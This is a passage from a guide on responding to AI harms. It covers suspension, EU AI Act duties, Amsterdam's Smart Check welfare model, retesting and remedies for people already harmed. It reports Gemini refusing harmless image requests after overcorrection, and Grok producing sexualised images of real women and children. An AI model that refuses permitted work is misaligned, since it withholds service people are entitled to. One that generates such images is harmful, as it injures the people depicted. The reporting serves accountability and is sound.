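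The multiplied score is still useful as a check. In the symposium exercise, a spreadsheet calculated a severity score to help participants judge whether their assessment felt right. A surprising score is a good reason to review the assessment. The owner should also check whether the ranking changes when assessors disagree. If one assessor gives harm A a probability of 4 instead of 2, its score rises to 100 and the two harms tie. When assessors' scores produce different rankings, the assessors should discuss the reasons instead of averaging the scores.

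### Avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate

HUDERIA sorts responses into a "mitigation hierarchy", from most to least preferred. For the mouldy bedrooms, it might look like this:

- **Avoid:** the chatbot no longer grades reports of damp, so it can't get them wrong.
- **Mitigate:** the chatbot still grades them, but a clerk checks each grade the same day.
- **Restore:** the company dries the room, moves the family out in the meantime and pays for medical care.
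- **Compensate:** the company pays for harm that it can't undo, such as months of illness.

For a system already in use, an owner usually needs several of these steps at once, because avoiding future harm doesn't help the families already harmed. The order matters most when a lower step is cheaper. Paying 40 families £200 each would cost £8,000, probably much less than faster repairs, and a company that considered only its budget might pay that every year instead of speeding up repairs. In HUDERIA, compensation is for cases where the other steps are neither possible nor effective.

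"Avoid" isn't always the safest choice for everyone, because tenants who work during office hours may rely on the chatbot to report a leak at night. The Council of Europe therefore advises working out how the harms depend on each other before choosing a response. A daily check by a clerk might protect families with damp bedrooms but delay every other repair.

### From a new instruction to withdrawal

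The responses below run roughly from least to most drastic. The entries are estimates for an ordinary organisation, and a particular system may differ.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Easy to reverse? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | Hours to days | Low | Yes | Users reword the request, or the filter blocks harmless ones |
| Changed threshold | Hours, plus a test on past cases | Low | Yes | One kind of error falls and the other rises |
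| Retraining | Weeks to months | Medium to high | Only if the owner kept the old version | The model learns the same bias from the same records |
| Human review | Days to weeks | High, and it continues | Yes | Reviewers approve whatever the system suggests |
| Narrower use | Days | Some people lose the service | Yes | Staff or customers ignore the limit |
| Suspension | Minutes, if the owner has prepared | High while it lasts | Yes | The substitute is worse, or managers restart the system without fixing it |
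| Withdrawal | Days to switch off, months to replace | Highest | Hardly | The owner deletes records that people need for appeals |

An owner doesn't have to try these responses in order. It should choose the mildest one that will reliably stop the harm in time, and it can combine several, for example by suspending the chatbot's grading today and retraining the model over the next two months. A filter is a reasonable first response when a chatbot gives rude replies, but a poor one when it gives instructions for suicide, because a single reworded request that gets past the filter may be fatal.

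Owners overrate human review more easily than any other response. Suppose the chatbot grades 600 requests a day and gets 5% of them wrong. At two minutes each, checking every request takes 20 hours a day, or about three full-time clerks. If the clerks catch 60% of the 30 errors, 12 tenants a day still get the wrong grade, and the share caught may fall as the clerks get used to agreeing with the chatbot. The company can measure that share by adding requests with deliberately wrong grades and counting how many the clerks correct.

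Narrowing a system's use works best when the owner controls access. Google could screen customers before giving them its celebrity recognition tool. If a landlord only tells its staff not to use a chatbot's urgency grades for damp, some probably still will, so it should remove those grades from their screens.

The response also has to match the cause, since no change to the chatbot will shorten a six-week deadline for repairs. Every response needs a test of whether it worked, since even a small correction can cause a new harm.

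### When to suspend before the cause is known

An inquiry into the cause may take weeks, during which more people may suffer the same harm. An owner should suspend the system, or the part of it under suspicion, before the inquiry is complete if all of these are true:

- the harm is serious or hard to reverse;
- it is probably still happening;
- there is credible evidence, though not yet proof, that the system contributes to it;
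- the substitute is safer for the people at risk.

A rough calculation helps when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose three children a week fall ill in homes where the chatbot marked mould as routine. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that the chatbot is the cause, and the inquiry will take five weeks. The expected number of children made ill by waiting is six (0.4 × 3 × 5), even though the chatbot is probably not the cause. If the substitute is a telephone line where tenants wait 20 minutes longer, the company should suspend the chatbot. If it is a voicemail box that nobody checks, suspension could make more children ill.

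The owner of an AI system needs a working substitute before anything goes wrong, so that the system can be switched off. DWP could replace its advances model with random checks within days, since its staff already review a random sample. A hospital would find it much harder to switch off an alert system for deteriorating patients if it had stopped training nurses to spot them without it.

One duty manager, with a deputy, should decide whether to suspend the system. Staff should be able to reach one of them at any hour, and whoever is on duty must be able to act without asking the head of the project. The senior official who signs the assessment is often unavailable at short notice, and should decide on the restart instead. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because wrongly delaying a suspension may cause irreversible harm, while an unnecessary one interrupts service for a few days.

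The owner should never punish a duty manager who suspends the system in good faith over a false alarm, or the next manager will hesitate to suspend it. The owner should also rehearse a suspension, because the rehearsal may reveal that only the vendor can turn the system off. A deployer that rents its model needs a contract that lets it stop using the model at once without penalty.

### What the EU AI Act requires

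For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes some of these choices mandatory. The provider must correct the system, and the deployer must stop using it if it may endanger people.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act, and tell its deployers | Immediately |
| 20 | Provider | Investigate a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
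| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use if following the instructions may present such a risk, and tell the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay |
| 26 | Deployer | Report a serious incident to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the authority once a link to the system is established or reasonably likely | 15 days at most after learning of the incident |

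The last deadline is shorter for the gravest incidents. The provider has at most 10 days after a death, and two days after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, even when nobody is injured. If a benefits model led an agency to refuse claims unlawfully because of the claimants' ethnicity, the provider would have to report it even if every claimant had enough savings to live on. The authority receiving the report would then inform the national bodies that protect those rights. An agency that built its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

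Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to prefer suspension to a hurried patch, which could destroy the evidence.

Articles 20 and 26 are in the same part of the Act as Article 27, so they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 applies from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates. In practice, a provider has little to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The exemption for older systems whose design doesn't change significantly applies to these duties too. Data protection and equality law already apply, and may require an owner to act much sooner.

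Most chatbots and image generators are outside these three articles because their uses aren't on the high-risk list. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

### What owners are reported to do

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives the broadest account of how organisations respond in public. It covers 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, each represented by one news article. A language model listed the responses in each article and sorted them into 32 types. It found at least one response in 6,902 entries, and the study classified all but nine of those. The ranges below show the lowest and highest figures among the three databases.

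| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payments, or limits on sales and market access | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

One entry can have several responses. The percentages also leave out the 2,803 entries with no reported response, some of which didn't describe an AI incident. Including them lowers the share of entries with restrictions to about 14% to 18%.

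Press coverage explains part of this pattern. Journalists hear about lawsuits but rarely about an engineer changing a threshold, so the study probably overstates legal action and understates technical fixes. It probably understates denial too, because that category includes silence and delay, and journalists seldom write about a company that says nothing.

The study doesn't measure whether a company carried out its response or whether the response worked, so an announced plan counts the same as a finished repair. This matters because a company may not keep to its plan. After errors in its AI-written articles became public, the American technology news site CNET told staff in January that it would stop using the tool, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use it again.

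The labels are somewhat uncertain. When two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, they chose identical labels for only 81. Their labels overlapped on most of the rest, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

An owner can also correct its system for future customers without accepting responsibility for harm it has already done. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. The airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but it refused the refund. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

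### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late 2025, users found that they could post someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it. They did this to women and children, and the results appeared publicly on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of children in 11 days around the new year.

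Either ranking rule would have put this harm near the top, because it was grave, widespread and certain, and nobody can recall an image that strangers have copied. But X had never ranked it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess its risks every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One report did consider child sexual abuse material, and called its spread a "low risk item" because X judged that its controls were managing the risk. A low score like this is reliable only if the controls work and the assessment covers every part of the service.

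The company first responded publicly by blaming users. At the start of January 2026, its safety account warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning changed nothing in the system. On 5 January Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January, and RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that X met the deadline.

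X then restricted Grok in steps. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the tool, but subscribers could still do the same harm. On 14 January X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit photos of real people so that they appear in revealing clothes. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that Ofcom welcomed the new measures but continued its investigation.

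X could have suspended image editing on the first day. The harm was serious, irreversible and still happening, its link to Grok was obvious, and users would have lost only a way to alter pictures. Each day of delay allowed an estimated 2,100 more images of children.

Some governments acted faster than the company. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok by the time Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. A block also cuts off harmless uses, but governments can impose one without waiting for proof that a company broke the law.

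British law also limited the country's slower route. On 3 February Ofcom said that its investigation couldn't include xAI, the company that made the model and could change it, and that the Online Safety Act restricts its power over illegal images made with standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of the images spreading on its network. The British privacy regulator and authorities abroad opened their own inquiries, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

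Ofcom gathered its own evidence as well as using what X told it. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" on 17 February, in which its researchers would use X and Grok through their own accounts. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), gives one finding from the regulator's evidence, that in certain circumstances users who hadn't proved they were adults could still see pornography. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken the law.

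The fault was separate from the one that had started the investigation. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal images nine months after the investigation began, and had not issued even a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to have the site blocked.

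The restrictions did not appear to have ended the harm. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. Old images that nobody had removed would be a different failure from new ones that got past the filters, and would need a different correction.

The dispute over who is responsible has since moved to the courts. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user. The same month Jess Asato, a British MP whom users had targeted, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies.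 According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), they argue, contrary to xAI, that the businesses caused the harm by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much if regulators don't enforce the rules they already have. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open.

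## Making a correction and testing it again

After choosing a response, an owner has to make the change, then check whether the harm has stopped and whether the change has harmed someone else. The city of Amsterdam did this unusually openly with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city found the model biased, corrected it, tested it again and then abandoned it. It also gave its code and documents to journalists, who published figures for each stage in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them totals for each group.

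### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check would take over the caseworker's job of first screening applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them ending in a rejection, and less bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

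The model used 15 pieces of information, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which shows staff how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. One employee then checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

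The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so it covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

### The first bias test

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city measured what share of all the people in each group the model had wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures gave different results for the same model.

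| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| Share of the group flagged wrongly (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

The city's measure understated the gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. These figures imply that experts judged about 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch applicants. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could therefore count as wrongly flagged, which lowered their rate because the city calculated it as a share of the whole group. If the experts were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the true gap was even larger.

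The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which owners of AI systems rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others.

### How reweighting works

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, which left the records unchanged but made some count more than others during training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the rest.

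The following example is invented and uses a standard formula, which may differ from the city's. Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
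| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

The model never uses nationality, so the weights can affect its scores only through other information. Suppose 45 of the 50 non-Western applicants have several registered addresses but only 5 of the 50 Western applicants do, and that within each group having several addresses is unrelated to errors. Of the 50 people with several addresses, 29 were worth investigating (27 non-Western and 2 Western). An unweighted model gives these 50 people a score of 0.58, which is above 0.56, so it flags them all. It wrongly flags 18 non-Western applicants and 3 Western ones.

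With the weights, those 29 cases count as 25 (27 × 0.83 + 2 × 1.25), and the 21 people who needed no investigation also count as 25. The score falls to 0.50, and the model flags nobody for having several addresses. Here the weights remove a misleading clue. If the two groups actually made errors at different rates, the weights would also remove some true information, and the model could become less accurate.

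### From a good retest to a bad pilot

On past applications, the correction did what the city wanted. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The retest also showed that some biases remained and others had grown. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they were now at a greater disadvantage. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

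Some trade-off between the measures was predictable because the two groups' base rates differed. Reweighting also adds no new information about anyone, so it is more likely to move errors from one group to another than to remove them.

Between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

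| | Nationality: wrongly flagged more often | Sex: wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Western and non-Western almost equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

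The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it worked from the city's own totals, though the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Neither account can draw on a direct comparison of the two methods because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot.

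On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is a gap of about 22%, but allowing for chance, the true ratio of women to men wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times as many as it had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and collecting a sample that large at the pilot's pace would have taken at least that long. But Groot Wassink required certainty that the model did not discriminate. No test on a limited sample can provide that, and the caseworkers would not have met the requirement either.

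### Why the correction did not last

Nobody has established why the pilot went so differently from the retest. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Raising the threshold would have flagged fewer applicants, but it would not necessarily have spread the errors evenly across groups.

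The weights affect a model only while it learns, so they can't adjust for later changes in the applicants. Suppose the corrected model in the example uses irregular income instead of addresses. In the old records, 5 of every 50 applicants who needed no investigation had irregular income, whatever their nationality, so the error rates were equal. If the next year's figures are 8 of 50 Western and 3 of 50 non-Western applicants, the unchanged model wrongly flags Western applicants more than twice as often as non-Western ones.

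Equal results on old records can also be partly luck. When engineers adjust weights until the results on one set of records look fair, they also fit the weights to chance patterns in that set, which won't appear among new applicants.

### What the welfare recipients had said

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed Smart Check before the first bias test. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

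The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also objected to processing so much personal data to find so few irregularities, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. According to its letter, about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes, so it could have found problems in more than 3% of applications, but most applicants would still have had their data analysed when there was nothing to find.

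The city removed age and some other variables and continued. That dealt with the complaint about age but not with the other two. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. De Koning told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the Participation Council would never have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But one of its members, Anke van der Vliet, had asked a practical question about whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage. After the pilot, the city could not point to a clear advantage. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so the city can't consult it about any successor to the model.

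### What people concluded from the failure

One conclusion is that the method failed, because Amsterdam had money, time, outside experts, an explainable model and a willingness to publish, and still couldn't make the model fair. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave migrant women worse off. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15 of 100 Dutch men, 5 of 100 Dutch women, 5 of 100 migrant men and 15 of 100 migrant women. The rate is 10% for each sex and each nationality group, so testing one characteristic at a time would show no difference.

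Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues more broadly in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a model can meet a numerical target in countless ways, many of them unrelated to the reason for setting it. She adds that nobody can tell from the numbers whether a difference between groups is justified. Smart Check supports this criticism but is weaker evidence that correction can never work, because the city made only one correction, for one kind of difference, and used a threshold that was probably wrong.

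Another conclusion is that the pilot succeeded, because its bad results led the city to stop. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months, whereas in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. This argument is weakened by Amsterdam's return to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people, the same groups that the pilot model had treated worse. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision".

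The caseworkers have since had less scrutiny than the model did. In a draft letter to councillors in 2024, the City of Amsterdam described its protections against bias in the human process. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither measure shows whom caseworkers single out for investigation. From 2021 to 2023, the department received 301 complaints about how it treated people, but it didn't sort them by type. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

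De Zwart, Amnesty International and some welfare recipients conclude instead that such systems should not exist. The strongest form of this view doesn't depend on error rates. People who need welfare can't refuse to take part, and a model scores them based on what other people did in the past. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Supporters of AI can reply that a caseworker's hunch is also a form of profiling, and harder to inspect. But the city could also choose applications at random, which favours no group. Weerts thinks a careful system could be acceptable in some cases, but doubts that it would be worth the cost compared with preventing fraud.

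The decision to stop was right even if one rejects the third view. A model that leads to more investigations but finds errors at about the same rate as caseworkers isn't necessary, so it fails the test for limiting a right, however fairness is defined. The pilot can't show whether a model that worked would be acceptable.

### Google's images of people

A correction can also cause the opposite of the original fault. Early image generators tended to draw white people when a prompt didn't mention race. In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app and tuned it to show a range of people. Users soon received pictures of racially diverse Vikings and Nazi German soldiers, and of female popes.

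Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the tuning had not allowed for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google kept the rest of the app running and promised extensive testing before images of people returned.

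Gemini began generating images of people again in late August 2024, using a new model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google announced early access for paying users, starting in English, and said it had improved its test sets and had people try to provoke bad results. Gemini still would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of children.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, designed a test that detects both faults. It has 60 prompts. Some leave a person's sex and race open, such as "professor", and others fix one of them, such as "pope". Two measures work together:

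- Precision is the share of the characteristics shown that fit the prompt. If a model draws both men and women as popes, its precision for sex is 50%.
- Recall is the share of the fitting characteristics that the model shows. If it draws only men as professors, its recall for sex is 50%.

Imagen 3 had high precision but low recall, as did most of the other models. It seldom made the mistake that had embarrassed Google, but it showed too narrow a range of people where the prompt left the choice open. Friedrich and colleagues tried several corrections on another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding sex and race at random increased variety but produced more wrong images. Having a language model work out what the prompt left open and then rewrite the prompt gave the best results on both measures. The test is small, and some of its labels are odd. For instance, it lists "olympic medal winner" among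 the prompts that fix a person's race.

A larger audit found a similar lack of variety in a later Google model. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three models 150 prompts that mentioned an occupation, a place or a surname, generated 100 images for each, and compared the results with US census data. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did, and the skin tones in its images were lighter and more alike. These findings have two limitations: another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the images by race, and Imagen 4 Fast is a cheap version built for speed.

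The two studies show that the problem the tuning was supposed to fix remained after the public embarrassment ended. Neither compared the same product before and after February 2024, so they can't show that Google's correction brought the problem back. Political pressure has concentrated on the other fault. A US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) criticized a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. A company that tests only for what its critics notice will tend to correct one fault and bring back the other.

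### How to run the retest

The records that revealed a fault can't show that it has been fixed, because engineers have been adjusting the system to fit them. The owner should keep some cases out of the correction process or collect new ones, and calculate beforehand how many it needs to detect the smallest gap that would matter. Each time the owner reuses the same test, the system is more likely to pass by chance, just as each extra comparison between groups makes a false alarm more likely.

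The retest should cover every group in the original assessment, including those that had no problem before. For a generative system, it should include prompts where the correction should not change the output. The owner can set a rule in advance, for example that no group's rate of wrong flags may rise by more than a tenth, however much another group benefits. The retest should also cover combinations of characteristics, but these subgroups quickly become small. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 subgroups, so a pilot of 1,600 people would have 50 in each on average, and many would fall under the owner's rule for small groups.

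The owner can compare the system with the process without AI by randomly assigning half of new cases to the model and half to caseworkers. Investigators then check the flagged cases from both halves, and a sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing how each case was selected. This avoids the difficulty Amsterdam had in comparing a model in one period with caseworkers in another. Checking a third set of cases, chosen at random, would show whether either method is better than chance.

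The comparison should start without affecting anyone, as Amsterdam's first test did. The owner can then let the system affect a small share of cases, such as 10%, and increase the share only if the results hold. Smart Check's pilot was short, but it covered all incoming applications. Google limited its return to people who pay for the app and use it in English. They are a poor sample of its users, so the next stage should include the people whom the original fault harmed.

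The owner should set the date of the next check before the release. For a model like Smart Check, that could be after three months or 500 flags, whichever comes first. Later checks should follow cases through to the final decision, because groups can still be treated unequally after an even-handed selection. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) did this for a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions to examine disparities between groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. The owner should also correct its public statements after each test. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, updated in September 2025, still said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did.

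Finally, the owner needs to set a limit on the number of corrections before making the first one, because another attempt will nearly always look worthwhile. If Smart Check had delivered the savings the city expected, it would have earned back its whole cost in under three months, which is a strong argument for trying again, however often the model has failed. A reasonable limit is two failed corrections for harms that people can recover from and one for harms that they can't. When the owner reaches the limit, it withdraws the system. A team that still believes in the idea can propose a new system, but it has to start again with the question of whether to use AI at all.

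## Repairing harm already done to people

Correcting or withdrawing a system affects only future decisions. If a benefits agency repairs its fraud model in June, a woman whose payments it wrongly stopped in March is still missing that money, and by then she may have borrowed, fallen behind with the rent or lost her home. The decision against her stands until someone reverses it. Her deadline to appeal may have passed before she learned that the agency used a model. Other bodies, such as a credit agency, may hold copies of the accusation. The agency's records still list her as a fraud case, so its next model will be trained on that error.

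Pi and Proctor argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and also needs effective ways to remedy it. Owners of AI systems have a reason to neglect remedies, because correcting a system improves their product, while remedying harm means spending money and admitting fault.

### Five forms of remedy

In 2005 the UN General Assembly set out five forms of reparation for victims of gross human rights violations. The UN Guiding Principles use a similar list for harm involving companies.

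| Form | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Put the person back where they were | An agency restores a benefit it stopped because of a wrong score, pays the arrears and deletes the fraud label |
| Compensation | Pay for what nobody can undo | The agency pays a family for the home they lost while they had no income |
| Rehabilitation | Help the person recover | The company behind an image generator pays for counselling and legal help for a woman whose photo its tool undressed |
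| Satisfaction, including apology | Acknowledge the wrong | A police chief writes to a man whom face recognition confused with a suspect, and tells his employer that he did nothing wrong |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Make a recurrence unlikely | A hospital retests its alert system on the patients it had missed, and lets an outsider check the results |

Most victims need several of these remedies. A parent wrongly accused of fraud may need money to pay her rent and an apology so that her neighbours stop believing she committed it. A technical correction, even a successful one, provides only the remedy in the last row.

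### From stored decisions to payment

An owner that waits for harmed people to come forward will help very few of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongly graded repair requests, only 15 tenants complained. The owner should look for the others itself.

Suppose a fault in an agency's fraud model inflated the scores of people with irregular incomes for two years, and the model flagged 5,000 people in that time. Staff run the corrected model on their stored applications, and it flags only 2,400 of those people. The other 2,600 probably came under suspicion because of the fault. The agency should also review any penalties imposed on the 2,400, because investigators may have treated an inflated score as evidence. It should not use the review to open new fraud cases, or people will be afraid to answer its letters.

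The agency then writes to everyone on the list, in their own language, to explain what went wrong, what it will correct without being asked, and where they can get free advice. Some people will have moved because of the harm, so staff also need to try phone numbers and advice centres. If someone has died, staff need to try to reach their heirs.

Next, the agency reopens every decision that went against someone on the list. It reverses each one unless it can show, from evidence other than the score, that the outcome would have been the same. The agency must prove this because the claimant can't inspect the model. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. British and EU equality law already shifts the burden, but only after the claimant has produced facts that suggest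 discrimination, and those facts are usually in the owner's database.

Paying people without checking each case means some will get money they aren't owed, but checking also costs money. If s is the share of people who aren't entitled, P the payment and c the cost of checking one case, individual checks save money only when s × P is greater than c. With 10% not entitled, a payment of €2,000 and a cost of €500 per check, the agency would spend €500,000 on 1,000 cases to avoid €200,000 in wrong payments, and the 900 people who are entitled to payment would wait longer. A reasonable scheme therefore pays a standard sum quickly and individually assesses larger claims, such as for a lost home.

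Before it pays, the agency should make sure creditors can't seize the money and the payment won't reduce the person's other benefits. It also has to correct the copies of the accusation it sent elsewhere. It should publish how many people it identified, reached and paid, how long they waited, and how many cases are still open.

### The records this requires

None of this is possible unless the owner kept, for every decision:

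- the data about the person as it stood on that day, since later updates may have overwritten it;
- the version of the model, the score and the threshold;
- what staff decided, their reasons, and the amounts and dates of any money withheld;
- the organisations that received the result;
- a way to contact the person.

Data protection law requires owners to delete personal data they no longer need, but EU law makes an exception for data needed for legal claims. The owner can keep these records until the time limit for claims has passed, and block everyday access to them. Once it discovers a fault, it should stop all routine deletion of the records involved. If records are still missing, the affected person should get the benefit of the doubt, because the owner was responsible for keeping them.

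People harmed by generative systems are harder to find. If a company deletes chatbot conversations after 30 days, it can't identify who got dangerous advice two months ago, so it can only warn everyone who used the chatbot in that period. The victim of a sexualised image may never have used the system. The company then needs to search for copies of the image and let people who appear in such images report them without opening an account.

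### How often anyone gets a remedy

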